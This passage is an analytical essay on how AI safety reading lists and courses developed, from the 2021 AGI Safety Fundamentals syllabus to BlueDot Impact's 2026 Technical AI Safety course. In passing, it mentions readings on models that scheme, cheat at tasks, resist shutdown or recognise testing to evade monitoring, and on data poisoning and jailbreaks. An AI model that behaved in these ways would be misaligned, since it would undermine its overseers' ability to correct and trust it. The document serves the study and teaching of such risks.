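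The feedback from 2021 best supports the first of these reasons. Without the course, one participant would have spent another year or two occasionally reading technical papers, with less idea of which ones mattered. Another would probably have read most of the material eventually, but the course got them to the most valuable texts months or years sooner. Ngo's exchange over goal-directedness illustrates the fourth reason, because the objection to the omission depended on people reading the same list.

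Some people already working in AI safety doubted that a course was necessary. They had learned the subject from the original posts and papers, and thought that other serious people could do the same. The co-founder agreed that someone willing to study the sources alone and rebuild the problem from first principles probably had a good chance of becoming a successful researcher, and that there were few places for more graduates to go. But learning this way also favored people who had free time and happened to find the right posts. Because the objectors had all succeeded this way, they were badly placed to know how many capable people had not.

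The other early worry was that the course would draw attention to AGI and lead more people to build it than to make it safe. The co-founder thought this worry was reasonable before ChatGPT but had two replies. The first was that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, though applicants to a safety course have every reason to say so. The second was that after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, everyone was hearing about AGI anyway, so one more course made little difference. That is sound for later rounds, but it can't have been a reason for running the course in 2021. Some participants did go on to work at companies developing AI, which could count for or against the course depending on what they did there. The co-founder admitted that the replies hadn't satisfied everyone.

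*Intellectual diversity in AI safety* raises a different problem. It reports its author's impression that people in AI safety thought outsiders weren't worth talking to until they had absorbed the basic premises, roughly "all of Superintelligence and some of Yudkowsky". Expecting this background saves people from repeatedly explaining why one can't just unplug the machine. But if everyone has to accept the same reading before joining, the field becomes more uniform, and its members are more likely to make the same mistakes at the same time.

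The course's founders wanted some of this uniformity. The co-founder wrote that a syllabus presents a field's problems as the designer sees them and helps other people "download your model" faster, and thought a shared framework was necessary for building a field. The *Alignment 201* syllabus warns readers not to assume that researchers agree on how useful any given approach is, but this warning can't replace reading that participants haven't done.

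The course's effect on people's views is hard to establish. Of the 168 participants in the summer of 2021, 83 answered a survey at the end. Forty-two per cent of them were more concerned about AI risk than before, 5 per cent were less concerned and 49 per cent hadn't changed. On average, they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68 per cent and recalled that it had been 57.5 per cent before the course. People who disliked the course may have been less likely to answer, and those who answered had to recall their earlier views. They had also applied to a course on AGI safety, so most of them must have needed little persuading.

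Their comments suggest that the choice of readings affected both how worried they were and which agenda they preferred. One participant wrote that without the programme they wouldn't have come to see the importance of "OpenAI-style safety research, as opposed to MIRI style". This is only one comment, and Erwan picked it by hand from the feedback, but it fits the syllabus, which gave two full weeks to learning from human feedback and scalable oversight and half a week to MIRI's research. Other participants concluded that the AI safety community was too insular, or that a career in the field wasn't for them.

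Some other groups adapted the syllabus. Student groups at Harvard and MIT ran a version with eight two-hour meetings, and participants did all the reading during the meetings. In *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, they recommended this version to other groups that met in person and said Ngo had given them significant help with it. According to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the team behind the online course, now called BlueDot Impact, ran the round that began in February 2023.

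## Researchers' own reading lists and a test on outside readers

The Cambridge course changed the purpose of personal reading lists. Before it, researchers usually posted lists to introduce the whole subject. Krakovna (2016), in *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, chose texts for "relevance and/or brevity" and opened with pieces for a popular audience, such as Tim Urban's illustrated essay on the website Wait But Why. Krakovna was still adding to the list a year later, since it includes a newspaper article from 2017. By late 2022 researchers could send beginners to the course instead, and people who still made lists mostly used them to cover what it left out.

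### A list that begins with the course

In *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about* (2022), the forum user Akash called AGI Safety Fundamentals a decent place to start, but warned that a popular curriculum may get people thinking like everyone else, which is a problem if the field already keeps producing the same ideas. Akash suggested finishing the course in one to four weeks instead of eight and spending a few more weeks on something different, such as writing down naive ideas for solving alignment. Akash also advised people starting independent research to spend the first week or two without much contact with others, so that they form their own opinions before hearing other people's.

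Akash was more comfortable recommending texts about how to think than texts about what to think. The list gives four posts as examples of the first kind, which together take 25 minutes to read. They include the opening of Jacob Steinhardt's series "More Is Different for AI" and *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, which Akash co-wrote and recommended again further down. The rest of the page covers training programmes, funding and exercises. In one exercise, readers stop using words like "inner alignment" and "reward" for a while to see how this affects their thinking.

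Akash last updated the list in February 2023 and added a warning that it might be out of date. By then at least one of the programmes had closed. When a commenter asked to move the material to Stampy, a volunteer project that answers questions about AI safety, and maintain it there, Akash agreed.

Another commenter was struck by how little advice on "AI alignment with human values" said about human values, which the behavioural and social sciences had studied for decades. The commenter suggested books such as Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* and Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*. Somebody replied that the field was nowhere near needing them, because researchers were still trying to avoid deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The commenter answered that nobody should be advocating further AI research if alignment was that far off, and that "avoiding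 deceptive alignment" meant little without a fairly detailed description of authentic alignment.

That last claim seems too strong, because a developer can catch a model lying about a test result without a theory of human values. But the commenter could have made a better argument from the field's own literature. Rohin Shah had argued in the *Value Learning* sequence that an AI that learns values from behaviour needs assumptions about people's mistakes. Psychologists study those mistakes, so someone working on that problem would have good reason to read psychology. The only starting point Akash's list gave them was a link to one programme for social and natural scientists.

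A comment on the *7 traps* post makes a related complaint that alignment experts seem to assume every newcomer is in their early twenties and has no other expertise. The commenter thought people with established careers might avoid some of the seven traps but fall into others, such as believing that alignment research would progress five times faster if everyone understood the newcomer's pet field. The commenter admitted to having done this.

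### Nanda's interpretability papers

The beginners' course spent at most one week on interpretability, so anyone who wanted to work on it needed a longer list. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, first posted *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* in 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computations inside a network. In 2024 he replaced the list with a much larger version 2, for people with limited time who want to catch up quickly. He ignored the academic custom of citing whoever introduced an idea first, and openly favoured recent work.

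Popular research topics had changed a good deal in those two years. Eight entries in version 2 are about sparse autoencoders and their close relatives, and all eight had come out within the previous year. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that re-expresses this overlapping activity using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each unit will correspond to one concept. Nanda considered the technique among the most promising in the field. He also noted that finding the circuit behind one narrow task, very popular in 2023, had fallen somewhat out of fashion.

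Nanda told readers which parts of a paper to study and which to skip, and thought reading his notes might be about as good as skimming the papers. Some notes also correct misunderstandings. For example, after Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to make a version of its model Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, Nanda saw many people conclude that they needed sparse autoencoders to steer a model. He pointed out that they could probably use a much simpler method.

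He also listed papers because of their flaws. ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the method only had to produce the answer "Rome", which it could do by inserting a new fact strong enough to override the old one. Later researchers found no correlation between how easily a layer could be edited and how much it mattered in tests of where the fact was stored. An edited model could also complete "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in" with "Rome". Nanda thought the original paper was worth reading closely only as an exercise in spotting what went wrong, whereas the textbook authors Kuhn described would have left it out.

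Nanda wrote that he would "shamelessly recommend" his own work, and he marked 16 of the 41 main entries as his own, his team's or the work of people he had supervised through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. The true number may be higher, since he admitted that he probably hadn't always said when he was involved. Someone who learned the field from this list would overestimate his group's share of it.

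This is partly because he knew those papers best. He was fairly hard on some of them, describing one project, on how models store facts, as a failure and saying that his post on a fast approximation method poorly tested whether the approximation was any good. The list also helped lesser-known researchers, because many of the 16 papers have his MATS scholars as first authors. Merton wrote about famous scientists receiving too much credit for joint work, whereas here a well-known researcher used his name to find readers for junior colleagues, though only for those who had worked with him.

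About a year and a half later, Nanda wrote that the list "direly needs an update" because the field had progressed and his own views had changed. The list had taken him five to ten hours, and he thought a year of use made that time well spent. In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards work it could test on problems in current models. Newcomers who follow the 2024 list may therefore be preparing for research that Nanda no longer favours.

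Apollo Research made a similar list, *An Opinionated Evals Reading List*, of papers on evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do. The compilers chose papers that had saved them months of work. They too warned that their choices reflected personal opinion and that they had probably missed some relevant papers.

### Readings from outside the field

*If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training*, a blog post from April 2026, recommends what the blogger thinks is missing from the usual lists. The blogger assumes that newcomers will also read "classics" such as Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities" and excerpts from Bostrom. The post also mentions *Embedded Agency* and an essay by Paul Christiano as texts that often appear on reading lists. This is good evidence of a canon, though from only one person, because the blogger expected readers to recognise most of these titles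 without explanation. It is also evidence that Yudkowsky's work remained in the canon after the course had stopped requiring it.

The blogger looked for underused works that were fairly short or at least not dry, and preferred those that had anticipated later events or were written independently of the AI safety community. The choices include a 1973 story by Stanisław Lem about literature written by machines, C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, on people who learn to control human psychology and so the future, and Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, on how complex, tightly connected systems fail in ways that better engineering can't prevent. The blogger also recommends *4D Golf*, a $20 video game, to interpretability researchers because they work with spaces of many dimensions. Next are two of the blogger's own posts on high dimensions, the only self-recommendations. The blogger invited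 corrections, but the post has no note of later changes.

According to the post, reading lists leave out hands-on experience, habits of careful reasoning, the failure of complex systems, economic incentives, game theory and concrete proposals for governance. The complaint about reasoning would have sounded odd in 2015, when the standard recommendation was 333 essays largely about how to reason. Courses organised around machine learning had since dropped most of that material. The complaint about game theory is overstated, because CHAI's bibliography had a category for it in 2016, though the core readings of Ngo's course did not include it.

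One commenter doubted that game theory or governance could help solve technical alignment, except perhaps in making deals with AI systems that are not fully aligned. On this view, the remaining task is to persuade decision-makers to use the solution once somebody finds it. That seems too optimistic about decision-makers, who may be racing one another. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, one of the recommended books, is partly about why such races are hard to stop.

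The more practical difficulty is time. The blogger suggests using a leading AI model for about 20 hours of real work and keeping a log of its surprising failures. This alone would take longer than all the preparation for a 14-hour course, even without counting the books by Perrow, Schelling, James C. Scott and Elinor Ostrom. The blogger mentions perhaps displacing "some marginal things" from the usual curriculum but doesn't name any, so a course organiser who agrees with every recommendation may still not know how to fit them in.

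### An organisation's house list

Redwood Research, a non-profit best known for its work on AI control, drew its *AI Futurism Reading List* (2026) from a reading group for fellows on a strategy programme. The compiler picked ideas "regularly used by me and my coworkers", with a focus on Redwood's own topics, and asked readers to consider whether they agreed and how well the predictions had held up. The list therefore shows what one organisation wants new colleagues to know, which is narrower than what the field expects them to know.

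The core lasts four weeks and takes up to eight hours a week, so it allows more than twice as much reading as a seven-week, 14-hour course. The first week covers how soon powerful AI will arrive and how fast it will improve, the second covers misaligned AI taking over, the third control, and the fourth governance. The compiler was much less confident in the governance choices. Stars mark the texts to read first if a participant has only an hour.

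Redwood's staff wrote many of the control readings in the *AI Futurism Reading List*, including the starred introduction to the subject. That week has 20 recommended texts, plus one marked "Counter" that argues against control research. The optional readings include other dissent, such as a case for AI taking several more decades and a rebuttal of one argument for expecting AI to scheme, which means behaving well in training so that it can gain power later. One exercise asks participants for two estimates of the probability of scheming, first from the arguments in a long report and then from everything they believe. This is a sensible way to stop people from mistaking a persuasive text's conclusion for their own opinion, though the fellows' other reading on the question would mostly have come from the same list.

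Some older texts remain. Christiano's "What failure looks like", a core reading in Ngo's 2021 syllabus, is a recommended reading in week 2. Yudkowsky and Bostrom are absent even from the long extended section. Two works by Schelling appear there under the heading "Trading with AIs", the one use for game theory that the sceptical commenter had allowed.

The list was fairly new in late 2026, and its most recent dated entry is from May of that year. But the compiler warned that a newer list had largely replaced one of the extended sections and that later work had made one of the optional readings on the speed of AI progress somewhat obsolete.

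### Eight texts and 28 readers

All these compilers worked from their own experience and that of people around them. Vael Gates and Collin Burns, in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), tested introductory texts on people outside the community instead. They chose authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences in 2021 (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). The results come from 28 people, although a few texts had 29 or 30 ratings.

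The participants read all the texts, or watched some of them as videos, in a fixed order that took about three and a half hours:

1. Stuart Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine" and Sam Bowman's appeal to language researchers to engage with AI safety gave a short overview.
2. Steinhardt's introduction to "More Is Different for AI" and the first three posts of the series dealt with ways of thinking about future systems.
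3. The first 37 minutes of a talk by Joe Carlsmith made the case that AI seeking power could be an existential risk.
4. An essay by Ajeya Cotra explained why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning.
5. A talk by Christiano surveyed research directions.
6. A talk by Gates reported on interviews with about 100 AI researchers.
7. A post by John Schulman answered common arguments about alignment.

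Participants rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. Gates and Burns reported the results as approximate rankings. A range in the table means they grouped several texts together.

| Text | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
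| Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano | 6–7 | Not ranked | 4–7 |
| Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Steinhardt came first on all three measures. Texts by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith took the last three places overall, although Gates and Burns thought these texts were great and had the impression that effective altruists liked them too. Cotra did better on informativeness, tying with Russell and Schulman. In written answers, participants repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and texts by AI researchers, and objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions by machine learning researchers for their colleagues. Ngo had already moved in this direction that year by adding two of Steinhardt's posts to the core of his course and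 removing Carlsmith's report from it.

### The argument over the ratings

The differences at the top of the ranking are small. Steinhardt's text had an average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's had 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2 and 29 ratings. A commenter calculated that if participants in general liked the two equally, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 29 per cent of the time. Gates wasn't surprised. They had considered a formal test for all the ratings but gave up because they couldn't work out how to handle three scores from each person for each text. The commenter's calculation is rough because it treats the two sets of ratings as coming from different people. Comparing each participant's own two scores would have been a better test. Chance is a less likely explanation for Carlsmith's position, since he was last or in the bottom pair on every measure, but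 the three measures come from the same few people and surely overlap.

The sample may also have been unrepresentative. Gates reported that for the earlier interviews, which drew on similar conferences, usually fewer than 5 per cent of the people contacted replied, and those who did tended to be friendly and have time to spare, or to want the money. If the pilot drew a similar response, its participants were probably more patient with AI safety than their colleagues, and the average researcher might have liked all eight texts less.

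Commenters mostly worried about what the ratings measured. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and never explicitly claim that AI could cause human extinction, while Carlsmith's talk is about little else. People may have preferred Steinhardt because he said less that they could disagree with. On these measures, an excellent article about something other than AI risk could have won. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field and hear its basic arguments. Several people wanted to know how much each text had changed participants' minds, which Gates and Burns had not asked.

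Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation, that the post should have made this clearer, and that there was no evidence on what researchers thought or did afterwards. Gates thought a lot depended on whether people need to think about existential risk to do useful alignment research. If they don't, a text that interests them in strange behaviour by large models may be enough. If they do, Steinhardt's high scores could be misleading, because he may have won readers over by leaving out existential risk.

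The participants also knew who had written each text. One commenter suspected that "speculative" and "philosophical" were partly judgements of status, and suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, crediting Cotra's essay to a respected machine learning researcher. Lewontin and Hubby did something similar with their two papers. Gates thought status probably did matter but lacked the time, money and access to researchers to run the experiment. Gates's own talk is a partial counterexample, since it came second although Gates was not an AI researcher. But participants probably knew that the talk was by the person running the survey, who had yet to pay them. Gates doubted that this had helped the talk much, because people had been happy to criticise it.

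The fixed order is another problem. Everyone heard Carlsmith's talk right after reading Steinhardt, which may have lowered the talk's score by comparison or raised it by preparing people for the talk. Gates and Burns could easily have separated such effects from the quality of the texts by varying the order between participants. They also had no ratings from people inside the community, so the contrast between the two groups' tastes relies on an impression of what insiders prefer.

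Some readers acted on the results anyway. One said that Steinhardt's and Gates's pieces would be their "go-to from now on until something better comes along". Gates, too, often recommended Bowman's article first. A list-maker who wants a machine learning researcher to finish the first text and be willing to start another could reasonably do the same, though the study gives no guidance on which text should come second.

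Others disliked choosing texts by how well readers receive them. One commenter had suggested starting with uncontroversial arguments and letting people work out the implications for themselves, and had compared this to a type of propaganda. Another was alarmed and replied that the community should select arguments because they are true. A technique for making people receptive, they said, works equally well for false arguments. The first commenter withdrew the comparison but defended the approach. They argued that drawing people's attention to a topic leaves them free to reject one's conclusion, and said they would be happy for someone who thought AI posed no such danger to try the same method on them.

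One commenter also objected that the exercise took the arguments for granted and treated disagreement as a problem of framing. The commenter thought many participants already knew the basic case and didn't accept it, and found it suspicious that the community gave their judgement so little credit. In reply, Gates pointed to the part of their talk about researchers' actual reasons for disagreeing, and added that AI researchers might have different goals, since someone who thinks the risk is high can still have selfish reasons to work on AI. Such reasons could explain why a researcher stays in the job, but not why the participants disagreed with Carlsmith. His low scores alone don't show whether they misunderstood his argument or found a fault in it.

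## How BlueDot Impact revised the course, 2023 to 2026

Gates and Burns had ratings from 28 readers. By 2024 BlueDot Impact, which had taken over the Cambridge course, was collecting thousands of ratings in a single round, because participants could score each text out of five on the course website and add a comment. Ngo, a researcher, had compiled the syllabus alongside his own work, but Adam Jones revised it in 2024 as a BlueDot employee and published what he had learned from each round.

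### Scores out of five

In the round that began in March 2024, the core readings averaged 4.35 across 6,118 ratings, as Jones reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (2024). Ninety-one per cent of the core readings averaged more than 4.0. All readings together averaged 4.27 across 8,400 ratings, which implies an average of about 4.1 for the other readings.

The lowest-rated texts were an article about the chipmaker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability (both 3.7), followed by a guide to getting feedback (3.8) and a paper on trends in computing power (3.9). BlueDot dropped the Nvidia article and publicly asked for a better introduction to interpretability. Jones had already looked for substitutes for the other two that taught the same points, but hadn't found any. BlueDot therefore removed a poorly rated text only if it had something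 better or could do without the topic.

In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024), Jones explained why BlueDot relied heavily on ratings. BlueDot ultimately wanted its graduates to do useful work on important problems, but it couldn't easily tell whether they did or how much the course had helped, and many would need more training first. It therefore used proxies, and for readings it treated higher ratings as better, "assuming the learning objectives are still being hit".

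That condition matters, because a course designer can raise the ratings by replacing a hard paper with an entertaining video that teaches less. Jones looked at exercises, projects and interviews to see what people had learned, and thought they picked up the main techniques very well. But this was his overall impression of the participants, whereas he had a rating for each text.

A rating records how much someone liked a text or how useful they found it, soon after reading it. The comments show that people were rating different things. One person gave a single star for "usefulness to me right now" while agreeing that the text belonged in the course. Another marked down advice for aspiring researchers because they weren't one. A third was unconvinced by an article that many others had called convincing. Averaging the ratings hides these differences. Most of the very low ratings came from people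 who found a text too easy or too hard, in roughly equal numbers, and Jones concluded that the level was about right. That seems fair, given how few such ratings there were.

Ratings of a course's readings can't show that a text is missing. After the June round, one facilitator suggested that the techniques in the course didn't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems underlying alignment. Someone could hold that view and still give every reading five stars, because each text may explain its own technique well even if the course should have selected different ones.

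Jones considered more than the ratings when revising the course. The June round had a new session on robustness, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and AI control, and every reading in it averaged above 4. He still considered dropping AI control, because later sessions didn't build on it, good texts were scarce, and people could easily learn about it afterwards. The session on mechanistic interpretability had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints in the final survey, where several people said the readings were very tricky. Only the session that introduced alignment averaged 4 or less. Jones also thought it taught its intended material poorly, and some facilitators said the course was unclear about its focus on catastrophic risks. He planned larger changes to that session for October.

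BlueDot also had some evidence that participants thought alike. In one activity, they marked where they stood on a series of statements. In the March round they "agreed probably too much", so Jones tried more controversial statements. The readings may have produced this agreement, but BlueDot selected participants from its applicants, who may have agreed before the course began. Jones also found that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking why it might fail. He may well be right, but participants who think an approach is hopeless would get less practice at explaining why.

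The course was improving on the measures that BlueDot could count. In March 2024, 74 per cent of participants attended the last taught session, compared with an estimated 44 per cent in the early 2023 round. The share who submitted a project rose from 17 per cent in early 2023 to 36 per cent in March 2024 and 50 per cent in June. BlueDot had changed a great deal besides the readings, including the activities and the help it gave with projects, so these figures are weak evidence about the readings themselves.

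### Twenty readers

In the March round, a further reading rarely had more than 20 readers. Jones excluded texts that had once been core or that an exercise referred to, since they would have skewed the count. The core texts had many more readers. If the four lowest-scoring texts were the only ones at or below 4.0, the core had about 44 texts, which got about 140 ratings each on average. A further reading with 20 readers would then have had about a seventh as many readers as the average core text had ratings.

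Jones decided to spend most of his effort on the core. He noted that the 20 might be the most committed participants and so worth helping, and that others might have read optional texts without ticking them off. Even if the true number was twice as high, making a text optional was close to removing it from the course. If participants behaved the same way in 2022, most of them skipped the seven readings that Ngo made optional that year.

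The demotion is also hard to reverse through ratings alone, because so few people open the text that it gets hardly any ratings. A course designer has to decide to bring it back. Ngo listed Ajeya Cotra's essay "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" as optional in 2022. By early 2023 it was in the main materials, according to a facilitator's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, and it was a core reading in late 2026. The researchers in Gates and Burns's test had placed it near the bottom for how much they liked and agreed with it.

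### How agent foundations left the course

Agent foundations lost its place in the course over three years, though its reading time did not fall steadily.

| Version | Place in the course | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Half of week 6 | 55 minutes |
| 2022 | Part of week 7, with governance and careers | 25–30 minutes |
| Early 2023 | Week 7, as an alternative to governance | None, or 100 minutes |
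| 2024 | Two paragraphs in a post on topics not covered | About a minute |
| Late 2026 | No section | None |

In early 2023, groups could spend more time on agent foundations than in any previous round, but governance was the default. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, written by a facilitator, reports that his group chose agent foundations, although he would have preferred governance. This shows that some beginners wanted the theory when offered the choice, but one group is too few to show what participants in general wanted.

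BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8*, an archived copy of the readings, has seven core texts. The first two are a video on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and the first part of *Embedded Agency*. Next is a text on logical decision theory by Yudkowsky, who had no core reading in 2021 or 2022, though it was core only for groups that took this option. The unit also includes Jesse Clifton's work on cooperation between AI systems, which had been a governance reading the year before.

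BlueDot Impact had removed the option by March 2024. In its plans for that round, the later taught sessions were on learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability, technical approaches to governance, and ways to contribute. The March 2024 ratings therefore can't have been the reason for the removal. Participants' feedback from 2023 may have contributed, but BlueDot's later explanation doesn't mention any.

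That explanation came in June 2024, in a post for participants about what they hadn't studied. An eight-week part-time course, BlueDot Impact wrote, can't cover everything in a fast-moving field. The post has short passages on these subjects:

- Agent foundations.
- Developmental interpretability, which studies how the structure of a network changes during training.
- Shard theory, the view that a trained agent has many separate influences on its behaviour instead of a single goal. A hungry person breaks off work for lunch because this has worked well before, without calculating whether lunch serves some overall objective.
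- Cooperative AI, on how systems built by different people might interact badly.
- Model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study them.
- Technical moral philosophy, on what goals would be good for an advanced AI to have.
- Other ways of training, including learning people's goals from their behaviour.

BlueDot gave no particular reason for leaving out agent foundations, and its two paragraphs on the subject contain a decent argument for including it. Most of the course was about neural networks like today's, but nobody knows whether future systems will use similar technology. Researchers also have no agreed definition of alignment, and agent foundations is "in some ways" the basic science that might supply one. An October 2024 version kept almost the same wording and added a reference at the end to a popular 2023 review article,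 probably the first *Shallow review*.

Inferring goals from behaviour, the last item on the list, had fallen further than agent foundations. It was prominent in CHAI's bibliography in 2016 and was part of the core in 2021, 2022 and early 2023.

Someone who wanted to set up a separate course on conceptual alignment, partly because BlueDot had dropped agent foundations, still thought the decision quite reasonable and gave fuller reasons for it in an online discussion. They argued that if powerful AI is coming soon, theoretical research has less time to produce results. They also thought that most participants would gain little from a single week on it so early in their studies, and that the week is unpleasant for everyone when much of the group wonders why it has to learn the material. Both reasons would apply even if the research were sound, though the first depends on a forecast that people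 in the field dispute.

The proposed course would have been for people who had read about alignment for months or years. It would have met twice a week, once on the readings and once for participants to try out their own ideas. BlueDot's co-founder encouraged the plan and suggested asking three to five experts what mattered most before drafting anything. Some of the material was already in the follow-on syllabus, *Alignment 201*. Its *Unit 7* is an optional track with two hours and 50 minutes of reading, including *Embedded Agency* and an introduction to infra-Bayesianism.

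A specialised course probably teaches this material better than one week of an eight-week introductory course. But it helps only people who already know they want to study the subject, and many newcomers would have first heard of it in the introductory course.

### The redesign of 2025

BlueDot Impact traces its next change to December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o3's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot concluded that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming, and interviewed more than 50 people across AI safety. Its questions included how soon AI would pose major risks, how much it would cost to keep such systems under control, and how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread.

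The experts disagreed about strategy. Those most afraid of malicious users leaned towards government control over the training and use of AI. Those most afraid of concentrated power leaned towards letting many groups train AI while making society more resilient. BlueDot didn't choose between them. It adopted defence in depth, a principle from nuclear safety and aviation, in which several independent safeguards are in place so that one can fail without disaster. The scheme has five layers:

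- Prevent: stop rogue, hostile or unsafe developers from training unacceptably dangerous models, for example through treaties and controls on computing power.
- Detect: find out what a system can do before it causes harm, through evaluations, interpretability and audits.
- Constrain: keep capable systems under control, through alignment, AI control and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).
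- Withstand: make society harder to damage, through biosecurity, cybersecurity and crisis planning.
- Adapt: adjust the economy and institutions to a world with AGI.

This is a sensible way to teach people who may end up on different sides of the argument, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, which not all the experts would have accepted. If five safeguards each miss one threat in ten and fail independently, only one threat in 100,000 gets past them all. If one weakness defeats all five, the figure is still one in ten. A model that can tell when people are testing it might pass its evaluations and avoid suspicion under later monitoring for the same reason. Someone who expects superhuman AI to work around any safeguard would put far more weight on prevention than on the other layers, and the diagram gives no weights. BlueDot acknowledges this, writing that the debate should be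 about how thick each layer is.

Alignment has a smaller place in the scheme than in Ngo's syllabus, where it was the subject of almost every week. *Unit 4* of BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course covers alignment in a 40-minute section on constraining dangerous AI, which also covers AI control and includes a guide to protecting models from theft.

BlueDot's aims had also changed. It wanted "an entire defensive workforce", including treaty negotiators, chip security experts and economists, not just a few researchers. Each new specialist it hired would look for gaps in a field, recruit people to fill them, train those people and place them in jobs. Guillory's account predicts new readings after this kind of change.

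Some of the new structure came from a more practical proposal in September 2024, when BlueDot Impact considered splitting its courses into modules. Almost two-thirds of the material in the alignment and governance courses overlapped, which bored people who took both and made staff repeat the work of reviewing feedback and checking how well each text worked. Long courses also put people off applying. The 2025 plan therefore had a two-hour starter course open to everyone, four foundational tracks (AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering and Technical AI Safety) and more advanced programmes to follow. By February 2026 BlueDot was running courses on three of those subjects, but its fourth course was on biosecurity instead of defensive engineering.

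### Technical AI Safety in late 2026

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, now a free 30-hour online course, descends from Ngo's syllabus. Participants take it over six days or six weeks. For each unit they do two to three hours of reading and writing, then meet for two hours with about eight others and an expert. They should already know roughly how developers train language models. Much of the general case about AI has moved to a separate course, *AGI Strategy*, which BlueDot strongly recommends taking first.

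- Unit 1 is about why building safe AI is hard. The six core readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* take an hour and 50 minutes. They include Cotra's essay, a piece on recent models that cheat at their tasks, and one on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Christiano's "What failure looks like", which had been core from 2021 to early 2023, is optional.
- Unit 2 is about training. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* begins with keeping dangerous material out of the training data, including a paper on how few poisoned samples it takes to corrupt a model. Participants then read about learning from human feedback and its problems. The last section surveys further techniques.
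- Unit 3 is about detecting danger. The core of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* includes a call for a proper science of evaluations and a pair of texts on models that seem to resist shutdown, one of which asks whether ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour. Participants then choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and study how it tests for safety.
- Unit 4 is about interpretability. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* pairs introductions with "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability". A practical section covers simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity, reading a model's written reasoning, and audits for hidden objectives.
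- Unit 5 starts from the assumption that some models will be unsafe. The readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* include an introduction to AI control and a paper on filters against jailbreaks. Later sections deal with threats to society, such as coups, pandemics and the collapse of infrastructure.
- Unit 6 has participants choose a focus, write a one-page plan, and look at jobs and fellowships.

(Some copies of the outline put interpretability before evaluations.)

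The core readings with listed times in the first five units total a little over seven hours, plus whatever participants read about their chosen company. In 2021 the core readings took just over 12 hours. Exercises and planning now take up much more of the preparation, so less time is available for readings than the 14-hour limit suggests.

In 2024, BlueDot listed model organisms and interacting AI systems among the subjects its course did not cover. The core readings now include model organisms in unit 4 and interacting AI systems in unit 1. AI control, which Jones had considered scrapping, is in unit 5. All three were growing areas of research with direct uses for current models. Agent foundations, shard theory and developmental interpretability still have no section.

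Scalable oversight had its own week in Ngo's syllabus but has since lost most of that time. The 2026 core has one text on it, BlueDot's own introductory article "Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?". The optional texts include four on debate and two on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. If participants still open optional texts as rarely as they did in 2024, few will read about the debate proposal in any detail.

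The course includes more dissent than the versions that earlier participants had complained about, but some topics get more of it than others. Interpretability gets the most. Besides the critical core text, at least three of the five optional readings argue against it or warn about its limits. One of them, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", was core reading in an earlier version of the alignment course, according to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6*. Learning from human feedback also gets a core text on its problems. Unit 5 has no equally clear critique of AI control, although Redwood's own reading list had one.

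The company readings need the most caution. For participants who choose Anthropic, BlueDot Impact lists the company's policy on safeguards for more capable models and its reports on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. These reports contain details that nobody outside the company could supply, but the company also decided what to test and what to publish. An earlier section includes AI Lab Watch, a site that rated companies' safety practices from outside, which participants can compare with the reports.

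One software engineer wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the course had filled in many gaps and that the interpretability unit "changed what I'm working on". This is a single account by someone who finished the course and liked it, but it is a more direct sign of influence than a rating because the engineer reports a change in their work.

### Ten thousand people

In late November 2026, BlueDot Impact said it had trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them were now working on making AI go well. It called its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field" and said it had raised $71 million in total.

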